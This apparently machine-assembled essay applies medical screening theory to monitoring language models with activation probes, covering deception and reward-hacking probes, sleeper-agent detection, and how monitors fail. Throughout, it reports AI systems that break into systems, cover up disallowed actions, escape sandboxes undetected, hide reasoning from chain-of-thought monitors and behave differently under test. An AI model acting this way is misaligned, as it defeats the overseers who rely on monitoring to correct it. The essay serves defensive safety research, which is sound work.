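# Screening deployed AI models for concerning internal computations: cheap probes, costly causal analysis, and the theory of medical screening

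## Screening and diagnosis, in medicine and in language models

A large language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time. Once deployed, it takes part in far more conversations than any team could study closely. Many models now also work as agents, which run code, browse the web and carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), one researcher who analysed the incident concluded that agents generate too much activity for people to monitor without the help of more AI.

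Volume is only part of the difficulty, because a model's written output may not show what the model computes. A model can reach the right answer internally but write the wrong one, or internally represent that a conversation is a test without mentioning it in the text. Developers can record these internal states, but interpreting them for even one conversation takes experts a long time, so someone has to choose which few conversations to analyze.

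Medicine has long faced the same sorting problem. Doctors give everyone a cheap test and give an expensive one to those who test positive, and over several decades researchers have developed a theory of how this arrangement misleads the people who run it. Much of that theory applies to language models, with one caution about current practice. A cascade applies a more expensive test only to the cases that a cheaper one flags. In the production cascades that developers have described so far, the last step is another language model that classifies the flagged text. Slow experiments on a model's internals are instead run on selected cases, in audits and in investigations after incidents.

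### The medical division of labour

Screening applies a cheap test to people without symptoms, while diagnosis applies a more expensive test to people already suspected of having the disease, often because they screened positive. Calder, Gavinski and Patel (2024), in *Statistical Thinking Part 3*, distinguish the two by how common the disease is in the group tested. It is very rare in a screened population and much more common among people who come for diagnosis. A first test selects the second kind of group from the first, because the people it flags have the disease more often than the screened population as a whole.

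The two tests therefore need different strengths. Early HIV testing began with a rapid test that detected the virus in nearly everyone who had it, so a negative result all but ruled out infection. The test also reacted to some people without the virus, which made a positive result weak evidence of infection. Doctors followed a positive result with a second test that was harder to perform but rarely reacted to uninfected people.

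AFMC's *Chapter 9 Screening*, part of a Canadian public health textbook, warns that screening is superficially attractive but can waste resources or do harm. To guard against this, Wilson and Jungner (1968) set out ten criteria in *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, a monograph for the World Health Organization. HealthKnowledge, a British public health site, reproduces them. The disease should be an important problem, with an accepted treatment and facilities for diagnosing and treating it. It should have a recognisable early stage, and doctors should understand how it develops from there. There should be a suitable test that the population finds acceptable, and an agreed policy on whom to treat. The cost should be in proportion to medical spending as a whole, and the search for cases should be ongoing.

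Some of these carry over to language models with little change. Someone has to define the condition before anyone can measure how well a test detects it. Without a definition, two examiners could easily apply the word "deception" to different conversations.

A screening test must also be acceptable to the people it affects. CancerCare Manitoba's *Criteria for a Cancer Screening Program* calls for a test that is easy to do, safe, reliable and acceptable to the public. For a language model, the test must be acceptable to the users whose conversations it scans and to the company that pays for the computing and bears the delay.

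The requirement for an agreed policy on positive results may be the easiest to neglect. The developer might respond to a flag by blocking a reply, sending the conversation to a human reviewer or postponing a release. If nobody has chosen among these responses in advance, the flag is logged but not acted on.

The criteria about early stages and natural history fit language models less well. Doctors can follow patients for years and learn how often an early growth becomes dangerous. In a chatbot, an internal computation may precede the sentence it leads to by only a few seconds, and there is no comparable record of which concerning computations would have caused no harm.

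### What there is to test inside a model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives from the layer below and passes the result upward. The output of the last layer determines which fragment of text is likely to come next.

Activations are the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer for each piece of text. They hold much information about what the model is doing, but people can't interpret the raw numbers by looking at them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool that translates activations into sentences. They used it at Anthropic while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In some cases the translations indicated that the model was treating the situation as an evaluation, although its text gave no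 sign of this. The researchers supported this finding with independent methods.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to score one property. A score past a chosen threshold is a flag. Probes take little extra compute because the model computes its activations anyway, and the probe adds only a small calculation. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes that detect an internal signal of reward hacking, which means gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task. Goodfire built these probes to work in real time.

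In causal analysis, researchers change a model's internal activity and check whether its behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. In one example from *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it got all of them right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They hypothesised that an internal feature connected with refusal kept the model from drawing on the correct option. Suppressing that single feature raised accuracy to 93%.

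A probe might have shown that the refusal feature was active whenever the answers were wrong, but the researchers had to intervene to show that the feature caused the wrong answers. They presented the result as preliminary, and it concerns one model on one artificial task. They also had to reject a series of other explanations first, which suggests why nobody does this kind of analysis for every conversation.

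### Four counts and five measures

Both kinds of test need a target condition, which is the state the test is meant to detect, defined independently of the test. Each case either has the condition or lacks it, and the test either flags the case or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes.

Calder and colleagues fill in these outcomes for breast cancer, using a riddle that the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer put to physicians. Suppose that 0.8% of women have breast cancer, that a mammogram is positive for 90% of the women who have it, and that it is also positive for 7% of the women who do not. For 10,000 women, rounded to whole people, the counts are these:

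| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive mammogram | 72 | 694 | 766 |
| Negative mammogram | 8 | 9,226 | 9,234 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

The base rate, which doctors call prevalence, is the share of the whole population that has the condition: 80 out of 10,000, or 0.8%.

The test flags 72 of the 80 cases that have the condition, and this share, 90%, is its sensitivity. It leaves unflagged 9,226 of the 9,920 cases that don't have the condition, and this share, 93%, is its specificity. The remaining 7% is the false positive rate.

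Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the condition, here 72 out of 766, or 9.4%. When Gigerenzer asked physicians how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have cancer, their most common answer was 90%. That is the test's sensitivity, the share of women with cancer who test positive. A patient who has tested positive wants to know the positive predictive value instead.

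The predictive value depends on who takes the test, whereas the riddle treats sensitivity and specificity as fixed. Calder and colleagues repeat the calculation with the same mammogram for women who have found a lump in their breast, assuming that 20% of them have cancer. Of 1,000 such women, 180 with cancer and 56 without it test positive, so 76% of positive results are correct. Bayes' rule is the general formula for this calculation, and it matters most when the condition is rare.

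AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) describes how well a test's scores separate cases with a condition from cases without it, across all thresholds. Most tests yield a number, and someone has to choose the cutoff for a positive result. In an example from Calder and colleagues, a strict cutoff catches about half of the sick people and flags no healthy ones. A looser cutoff catches 70% of the sick and flags 10% of the healthy, and an even looser one catches 90% and flags 30%. Plotting sensitivity against the false positive rate at every cutoff gives the receiver operating characteristic curve. Analysts first used such curves in the Second World War to judge how well radar operators told enemy aircraft from their own. The area under the curve equals the chance that a random case with the condition scores higher than a random case without it. It is 0.5 for guessing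 and 1 for a perfect test.

The mammogram table also gives an AUROC if positive and negative are the only possible scores. For a randomly chosen pair of women, one with cancer and one without, the chance that only the woman with cancer tests positive is 0.90 × 0.93, or 0.837. The chance that both get the same result is 0.156. Statisticians count half of such ties, so the AUROC is 0.837 + 0.156/2, or 0.915.

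That calculation doesn't use the base rate, so AUROC alone doesn't determine how often a probe's flags will be right in use. An AUROC of 0.915 is compatible with flags that are right 9% of the time or 76% of the time.

### Screening conversations and screening models

Each case in the mammogram table is a woman. In a study of language models, either of two things could count as a case, and the meaning of the measures depends on which one the study uses.

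*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, distinguishes three things developers do: audit a model before deploying it, monitor its activity during operation and investigate incidents afterwards.

Monitoring takes one model as given and checks individual inputs, replies or whole conversations. There are very many of these, and most are harmless. A false alarm interrupts a user or takes up a reviewer's time.

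An audit tests whether a model as a whole has some concerning tendency, either before or during its release. A false alarm could delay a product, and a miss exposes every user to the tendency. Audits also have very few models from which to estimate a test's error rates. If a test clears all ten of ten models known to be harmless, its false positive rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ten thousand harmless conversations without a flag would lower that limit to about 0.03%, provided the conversations were independent and resembled those in actual use.

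The conversation and the model are easy to confuse as units of screening because auditors learn about a model by running conversations through it. Auditors cannot conclude from a few flagged conversations that a model has a general tendency, or from a clean sample that it lacks one. If a behaviour occurs once in a million conversations, an audit of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including an instance of it.

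Investigating an incident is like diagnosing a patient who already has symptoms, whereas medical screening tests people who have none. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models and others have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. Investigations of such events often depend on what was happening inside the model when it acted, and internal analysis is a natural tool for finding out. But the investigators already know that something went wrong, so their success is weaker evidence of how well the same methods would work on probe flags, most of which might be false alarms.

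### Why internals matter more in 2026

Until recently, developers could monitor language models mostly by reading their outputs and records of their actions. AISI's *Technical primer* (2 December 2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is functioning as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. In practice, a second language model often reviews the first model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes while working on a task. The primer warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

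AISI published test results the same day. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than they had expected. The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, in the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, and did so without written working. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads only the text will miss any reasoning that a model does without writing it down.

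Another test examined monitors that see only actions. Researchers told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so it escaped undetected in roughly 16% of all runs. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The trend is still worrying, but the results do not measure how often deployed models evade monitors unprompted.

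OpenAI's researchers expect the trend to continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) reports that models reason better without written steps as they get better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, can also make models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains. The researchers call these two measures imperfect proxies, but conclude from them that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as developers scale them up.

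This prospect has changed what Anthropic's interpretability team works on. The team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work, but Lindsey writes that it now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalising its reasoning. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly.

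All of this is evidence that reading is getting less reliable, but it doesn't show how well probes work. Activations may also become harder to read. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which summarises the May report, lists human-interpretable internal representations among the properties of today's systems that may not last. It finds that newer oversight methods are not yet mature enough to make up for what the older ones are likely to lose. Some of the loss could go unnoticed, because developers do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on.

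## What counts as a concerning internal computation

In *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues (2025) want a target condition to be defined so clearly that a person who knew everything about a patient could say whether the patient had it. Their example is a CT scan for lung cancer, where the condition is defined as at least one malignant lesion in the lung, without mentioning the scan. Since researchers never know everything about a patient, they use a reference standard, such as a biopsy, as a proxy for the truth, though even a biopsy is sometimes inconclusive.

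Suppose a developer instead defined deception as whatever makes a deception probe score above 0.9. The probe would have perfect sensitivity and specificity at that threshold, but the developer would learn nothing. Real studies make a milder version of this mistake, which statisticians call incorporation bias. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* gives the example of a study on whether a hand X-ray can predict which broken fingers will need surgery. Surgeons use the X-ray to decide whether to operate, so it seems more accurate than it is. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, the bias often arises when the reference standard is a clinician's judgement. A reviewer who sees the probe's score before deciding whether a conversation was deceptive would introduce the same bias.

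An independent definition can also reveal that a probe has learned to detect the wrong thing. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes for truth, lying or deception on three sets of cases that separate truth from properties that usually accompany it. In one set, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The researchers compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square ones. A probe that had learned to detect obedience would rate the wrong answer as the honest one. Every probe failed at least one of the three tests.

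### Text, representation, use and disposition

People use phrases like "deceptive computation" to mean at least four different things: the text of a conversation is about a harmful subject; the model represents a concept such as deception, meaning that its activations encode it; the model uses that representation to do something concerning, such as misleading the user; or the model has a lasting disposition to do so across many conversations. The third meaning has to include the concerning act, because a model presumably also uses its concept of deception to describe a fraud accurately.

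A measurement meant to detect a model's internal state can easily pick up the topic of the conversation instead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool, which translates activations into sentences, to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested. They found such signs in 2 of 50 coding sessions from ordinary work at Anthropic, and both sessions were conversations about designing tests.

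Representation and use are harder to tell apart. In another of their cases, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict with the tool. The translated activations referred to deception only at the point where the model wrote the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had detected the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. A probe for the concept of deception might well have flagged this conversation, and the flag would have been correct under the representation definition.

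The researchers found better evidence that the same model used its representation of a reward when they asked it for a random odd number but gave it instructions containing a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers altered the model's representation of the reward so that even numbers were penalised, it gave odd numbers much more often.

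Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that an internal feature active during deception could help cause it or be a by-product. Either might be worth probing for if it reliably accompanies deception. But a by-product would only be a sign of deception, as a rash is a sign of measles, and shouldn't be used to define it.

### State and trait

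A model's use of a representation on one occasion is a state, while a disposition to use it is a trait. A single high blood pressure reading, for example, describes a patient at one moment, perhaps just after exercise. Doctors diagnose hypertension, a lasting condition, from several readings on different days.

Repeated readings in one place may still mislead. *White Coat Hypertension in Primary Care* describes patients whose blood pressure is high in the clinic and normal elsewhere. European guidelines recognise this pattern when a patient has office readings of at least 140/90 on three or more occasions but a normal 24-hour reading during daily life. Doctors who miss it prescribe drugs to people who don't have persistent hypertension. An auditor who runs a thousand conversations that all look like tests has the same problem, since a model might just as easily behave better under observation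 as worse.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an audit exercise on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier researchers had trained this model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. One supposed flaw was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Adding chocolate to an omelette recipe is odd but harmless. The concerning condition was the motive behind it, and the auditors had to find that motive to succeed, not just list odd recipes.

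Researchers sometimes conflate a model's overall tendency to lie with whether a particular answer is a lie. Smith and colleagues discuss MASK, a set of test questions designed to measure how prone a model is to lying. Other researchers have used it to evaluate deception detectors, which requires a correct label for each answer. A benchmark could rank models sensibly by overall tendency even if many of its individual labels were wrong.

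### Five hard cases

The table applies the definitions to five cases, on the assumption that a model that writes about a concept or acts on it also represents it. There is no column for disposition because a single conversation can't establish a model's disposition.

| What the model does | Harmful subject in the text? | Concept represented? | Concept used to do something concerning? |
|---|---|---|---|
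| Writes a villain's lies | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Summarises a fraud trial | Yes | Yes | No |
| Considers cheating and refrains | Only if it writes this down | Yes | No |
| Says something it represents as false | Not necessarily | Yes | Depends on why it says it |
| Recognises a test without saying so | Not necessarily | Yes | Only if this changes what it does |

The fraud trial is the easiest case. Any definition of deception that counts it as positive is too broad, so the target condition can't be the presence of text about deception or the model merely representing deception.

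Researchers disagree about whether a model is lying when it says something false while playing a character. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who is hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a scene in which it snapped to attention and assured the President that every document was safe. Under MASK's rules, this answer is dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt this, since the model seems to have treated the prompt as a fiction exercise, and an actor who speaks false lines isn't trying to fool the audience. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says in its default role as a helpful assistant, even when the statement suits the character it is playing. They argue that a user who reads that the Moon landing was staged meets the same falsehood whatever went on inside the model. Their definition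 is sensible for protecting users from false claims, but using it to screen for models that deceive people on their own account would count a good deal of ordinary role-play as positive cases.

A model that considers cheating but refrains counts as positive only under the representation definition. However, a test may have to classify a run before the model has decided. In the experiment with odd and even numbers, the translated activations indicated at one point that the model was considering both kinds of answer and had not settled on either. At that moment, a run that later disobeyed the user could look the same as one that later complied.

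For false statements, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, offer the most exact definition. A response contains a knowing falsehood if it asserts at least one thing that the model believes to be false. They accept three kinds of evidence for what a model believes:

- The conversation itself contains clear evidence of the fact, for instance in the output of a tool.
- The model states the fact once the researchers remove whatever gave it a reason to lie.
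- The model did well in training that it could not have done well in without absorbing the fact.

Under this definition, a true statement can count as a knowing falsehood if the model is mistaken about the facts. The wording alone may not be enough to identify a knowing falsehood either. The researchers tested two models that denied having a certain hidden goal, one truthfully and the other falsely. The transcripts had the same structure, yet a probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

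The definition deliberately omits any requirement of intent and excludes statements that mislead without being false. Smith and colleagues focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. They compare an opossum that plays dead by instinct with a poker player who bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably closer to the opossum, though it may well produce knowing falsehoods. They also describe a model that learned to summarise loan applications in harsher language when the applicant had a disfavoured nationality, which got past a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. Such a summary could mislead its reader without containing a false sentence.

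A model's beliefs are also hard to determine. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept to this so firmly that they think the prompt had changed what it believed. If they are right, Gemini wasn't lying when it gave its name as Qwen, though the answer would still count as a lie if judged against its default beliefs.

The last case is a model that recognises a test and doesn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unspoken recognition in 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6. They found it in more than 5% of transcripts for ten of the evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. They note that a model's true belief is unobservable, so they checked whether their measure changed as expected. It tended to fall when they made the test questions more realistic.

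A model does no harm merely by correctly recognising that it is being tested. This recognition becomes concerning if the model then behaves differently, because the test no longer predicts what the model will do in use. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to use type hints, which are optional notes in program code, more often when a task looked like an evaluation. They then suppressed every detectable remark about being tested from the models' reasoning. The gap in type-hint use between tasks that looked like evaluations and those that did not was still 7% in their main model and 65% in a smaller one, so the absence of such remarks did not show that the behaviour had gone.

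Of the four definitions, "use" best fits these cases as a target for monitoring conversations, and "disposition" as a target for auditing models. Both are incomplete until someone specifies the act of concern. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that a single all-purpose deception probe raised AUROC by only 0.032, while picking in hindsight the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues advise organisations to define the specific threat first, then choose a probe to match.

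### Harmful requests are easier to define

Deployed screening appears to aim mostly at users' harmful requests, which are a simpler target. Anthropic, for example, flags traffic that contains harmful content or attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used some of that traffic as a comparison group. A developer can write down which requests it won't serve, and a reviewer can usually apply the rule by reading the conversation. Even in borderline cases, such as a chemistry student with an alarming question, the reviewer doesn't need to know what the model represents as true.

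Deception becomes almost as easy to label if researchers only count lies that contradict something earlier in the conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this for the 163,016 transcripts they used to train their probes, and estimated that only 0.74% of the labels were wrong. That estimate relies on another language model as the judge. The worry about hidden computations is mostly about lies a model tells about its own goals, which are harder to label because the evidence is outside the transcript.

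### Real conditions that would never have caused harm

A correct flag can still be useless, as in medical overdiagnosis, where screening detects a real condition that would never have harmed the patient. *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* (Piessens, Van den Bruel and colleagues, 2025) notes that people often confuse overdiagnosis with a false positive, where the patient doesn't have the condition. *Beyond Overdiagnosis* reports estimates that in regions with ample medical resources, almost half of thyroid cancer cases in men and more than 80% of those in women may be overdiagnosed.

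Doctors cannot tell which patients are overdiagnosed, because a harmless tumour looks like a dangerous one at the time of diagnosis. Most people with either kind therefore get treatment, along with its side effects and costs. Overdiagnosis can be seen only in population statistics. Some researchers use the word only for conditions that would never have caused symptoms, while others extend it to any diagnosis that does more harm than good.

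A screen might flag a model that represents a plan to cheat but never acts on it. The flag is a false positive if the target condition is use of the representation. If the condition is the representation itself, the flag is correct but may be overdiagnosis.

Flagging a model that considers cheating but rejects the idea is arguably overdiagnosis, like detecting a thyroid cancer that would never have caused harm. The representation of cheating is real, but it would not have led to cheating, and the developer's response to the flag still has downsides. The model may even be working as intended.

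One argument for counting computations that haven't affected output is that screening exists to find problems before they do damage. A plan that has had no effect so far may still have one when a better opportunity arises. *Screening and overdiagnosis* distinguishes diseases that are inconsequential by nature from those that would have caused symptoms if the patient hadn't first died of something else. A computation that never influences output under any circumstances is like the first kind. A computation that would have led to cheating if the conversation had gone on longer is like the second, except that the patient's death ends the risk from the disease, whereas the same model keeps running in many other conversations after one ends. A flag that is overdiagnosis for one conversation can therefore still be an early warning about the model.

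Unlike doctors, developers can try to tell these apart by restarting the same conversation from the flagged point many times, under varied conditions, and counting how often the model goes on to act. A count near zero would suggest overdiagnosis, but only for the conditions the developers tried.

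## The cheap test: probes on a model's activations

Once a developer has chosen a target condition, they need labelled examples but little computing power to build a probe for it. The simplest kind is the linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activations by a weight and adds up the results.

### From labelled examples to a score

Training examples often come in pairs that differ in the condition and as little else as possible. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built such pairs for a deception probe on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They gave the model the same unfinished reply, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", under two instructions, one describing the model as an honest assistant and the other as a deceptive one. They used 306 true statements, each cut off five words early so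 that it could still end truthfully or falsely.

The next step is to run the examples through the model and record its activations for each token, a fragment of text that the model processes. Bajwa and Poesio recorded activations only for the tokens of the reply, 7 out of 56 in the Pluto example. The instructions contain the word "honest" or "deceptive", so a probe trained on their tokens could have learned only to detect that word.

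Researchers also have to choose a layer, usually by trying several and keeping the one that works best on examples held back from training. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

Training then fits a list of weights w and a single number b, the bias, so that sigmoid(w·x + b) predicts the label from the activations x. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into one between 0 and 1. Real activations have thousands of numbers per token, but this example uses three. Suppose the weights are (2, −1, 0.5) and the bias is −1. For a token with activations (1.5, 0.5, 1), the weighted sum w·x is 3 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 3. Adding the bias gives 2, and the sigmoid of 2 is 0.88. A second token with activations (0.2, 1, 0.4) gets −1.4 before the sigmoid and 0.20 after it.

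The training program computes a penalty for each example and adjusts the weights to reduce the total. The penalty is −ln(p) if the example has the condition and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, where p is the probe's output. If the first token came from a deceptive example and the second from an honest one, the penalties are 0.13 and 0.22. If the second had also come from a deceptive example, its penalty would have been 1.62, and the program would have adjusted the weights to raise its score. Statisticians call this method logistic regression.

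An even simpler method, which needs no fitting, takes the average activations of the examples with the condition, subtracts the average of those without it, and uses the result as the weights. With the two toy tokens as the only examples, the weights are (1.3, −0.5, 0.6), and the tokens score 2.3 and 0.

### One score for a whole text

The probe gives every token a score, but the decision to flag applies to a whole reply or conversation. The obvious way to combine the scores is to average them. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) averages the activations first and applies the probe once. For a linear probe, this gives the same result as averaging the token scores before the sigmoid.

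Averaging a probe's scores across tokens can hide a brief signal. If ten consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token text score 4 before the sigmoid and the rest score −2, the average is −1.94, compared with −2 for a text without the suspicious passage. Taking the maximum instead gives 4, so the passage stands out. But a harmless text with one stray token at 4 gets the same score, and longer texts are more likely to contain such a token.

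One compromise is to take a moving average over each run of ten tokens and keep the highest result. The suspicious passage still scores 4, but the stray token scores −1.4. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that blocks help with weapons of mass destruction. The system's probe was trained with a 16-token window, but in operation it uses an exponential moving average, which mixes each new score into a running total and so stores only one number. If the new score and the old total count equally, a stray token raises the total from −2 to 1, and the ten-token passage raises it almost to 4.

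Attention weighting uses a second set of trained weights to set how much each token counts. Suppose each of the ten suspicious tokens counts 400 times as much as an ordinary one. The 1,000-token text then scores about 2.8. But in a million-token text, the ordinary tokens outweigh the passage again, and the score falls to −1.98.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes on short texts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then hid such requests in long prompts full of code. Their ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

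| How the probe combines token scores | Attacks missed in long texts | False alarms on ordinary long texts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Exponential moving average, highest value | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention weighting over the whole text | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention weighting in ten-token windows, highest value | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The two attention probes also pass the activations through a small neural network first, so the rows differ in more than how the probes combine scores. Still, the pattern matches the arithmetic. Training the whole-text attention probe on long texts also eliminated most of its misses, but Kramár and colleagues found that this took 22 times as much compute.

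Averaging works well when the evidence is spread through the text. McKenzie and colleagues tested methods for detecting conversations in which a model's advice could have serious consequences. Averaging was among the three best, along with attention weighting and a related scheme. They suggest that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. A lie in one sentence of a long report is presumably more like the hidden cyberattack, with the evidence in one place.

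Monitoring a reply while the model is writing it is also difficult because the training labels describe whole exchanges. Two exchanges may open with the same harmless sentences before one turns dangerous, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to the penalty on tokens that the probe scores as more harmful. The harmless opening then has little effect on training, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange incurs a large penalty.

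### Setting the threshold

The last step is to choose the score at which the probe flags text. A common method is to run the probe on ordinary text and pick the threshold that flags a small share of it, say 1%.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most cases at such a threshold. In *AgentDecept*, a 2026 benchmark of deception by AI agents, a probe for falsified claims had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a 2% false positive rate on neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a 1% rate. The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues tested detected 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 55% for the best language model they tested as a monitor.

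### What a probe costs

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much computation a probe needs if it reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They count 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, so the probe has 188,416 weights. For each token, the probe does one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 377,000 operations in total.

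A separate language model used as a classifier has to process the text from scratch, which takes roughly two operations per parameter per token. Even a small one with 4 billion parameters therefore needs about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many as the probe. The exact dimensions of the larger model matter little, since the classifier would still need over 10,000 times as many operations as a probe twice the size. A probe on just one of those layers would need 8,192 operations, about a millionth of the classifier's total, which is in line with McKenzie and colleagues' estimate for their single-layer probes.

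These figures assume the model has already computed the activations. If the activations from an old conversation were not saved, probing it requires running the model on the text again.

A test that takes little compute need not be much less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. They set both to refuse 0.1% of a set of ordinary chats, then ran them on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to extract weapons information. The probe stopped nearly as many successful attacks as the classifier, but flagged more harmless scientific questions. Anthropic now uses a probe of this kind as the first step of a production cascade.

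### Sleeper agents

That probe looks for harmful exchanges with users. In 2024, Anthropic published *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, an early experiment on a model's own conduct. A sleeper agent is a model trained to misbehave when it meets a certain trigger. One of Anthropic's sleeper agents wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes if the prompt gave it as 2024. The researchers wanted to predict from the activations which prompts would trigger the bad behaviour.

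One of their training sets had just two texts. In both, a user asks the model whether it is a helpful AI, and the answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token, in a middle layer, and subtracted those for "yes" from those for "no". They used the difference as the probe's weights and applied the probe to the last token of new prompts, before the model had written any code. The AUROC was 99.3%, although the training texts contained no years or code. Similar questions also gave results above 99%, and the method worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and other bad behaviour.

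The researchers then checked this result in three ways. On a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper training, the same method did not separate the prompts. In the sleeper agent, questions unrelated to coding got low scores even when the year was 2024, so the probe wasn't merely detecting the year. But the best of 1,000 sets of random probe weights reached an AUROC of 95.3%. Most random weights did poorly, and nobody could have picked out the best set without knowing the answers. Even so, such a high score suggests that the two kinds of prompt were unusually far apart in this model's activations.

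Anthropic's own analysis supports that reading. In the middle layers, the model's activations on coding prompts differed most according to whether the prompt would trigger the bad behaviour. The researchers suspected that the sleeper training may have made this difference so prominent, and they left open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would show it. The experiment showed that a probe can work without any example of the behaviour it is meant to catch, but the conditions were probably favourable.

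### Strategic deception

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested probes on models that deceive for a purpose. The Pluto example is modelled on their training pairs. As Natarajan and colleagues describe it, each pair used the same factual statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not rely on whether the finished sentence was true. They trained the probe on Llama 3.3 70B by logistic regression and averaged its scores across tokens.

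In one of the held-out deception tests, the model concealed insider trading. In another, it deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on these tests, which looked nothing like lists of facts.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The code set the threshold so that 1% of individual tokens in ordinary replies scored above it, but the described method called for 1% of whole replies, each scored by its average token score. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies. The corrected threshold was therefore stricter, so the original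 must have flagged more than 1% of ordinary replies.

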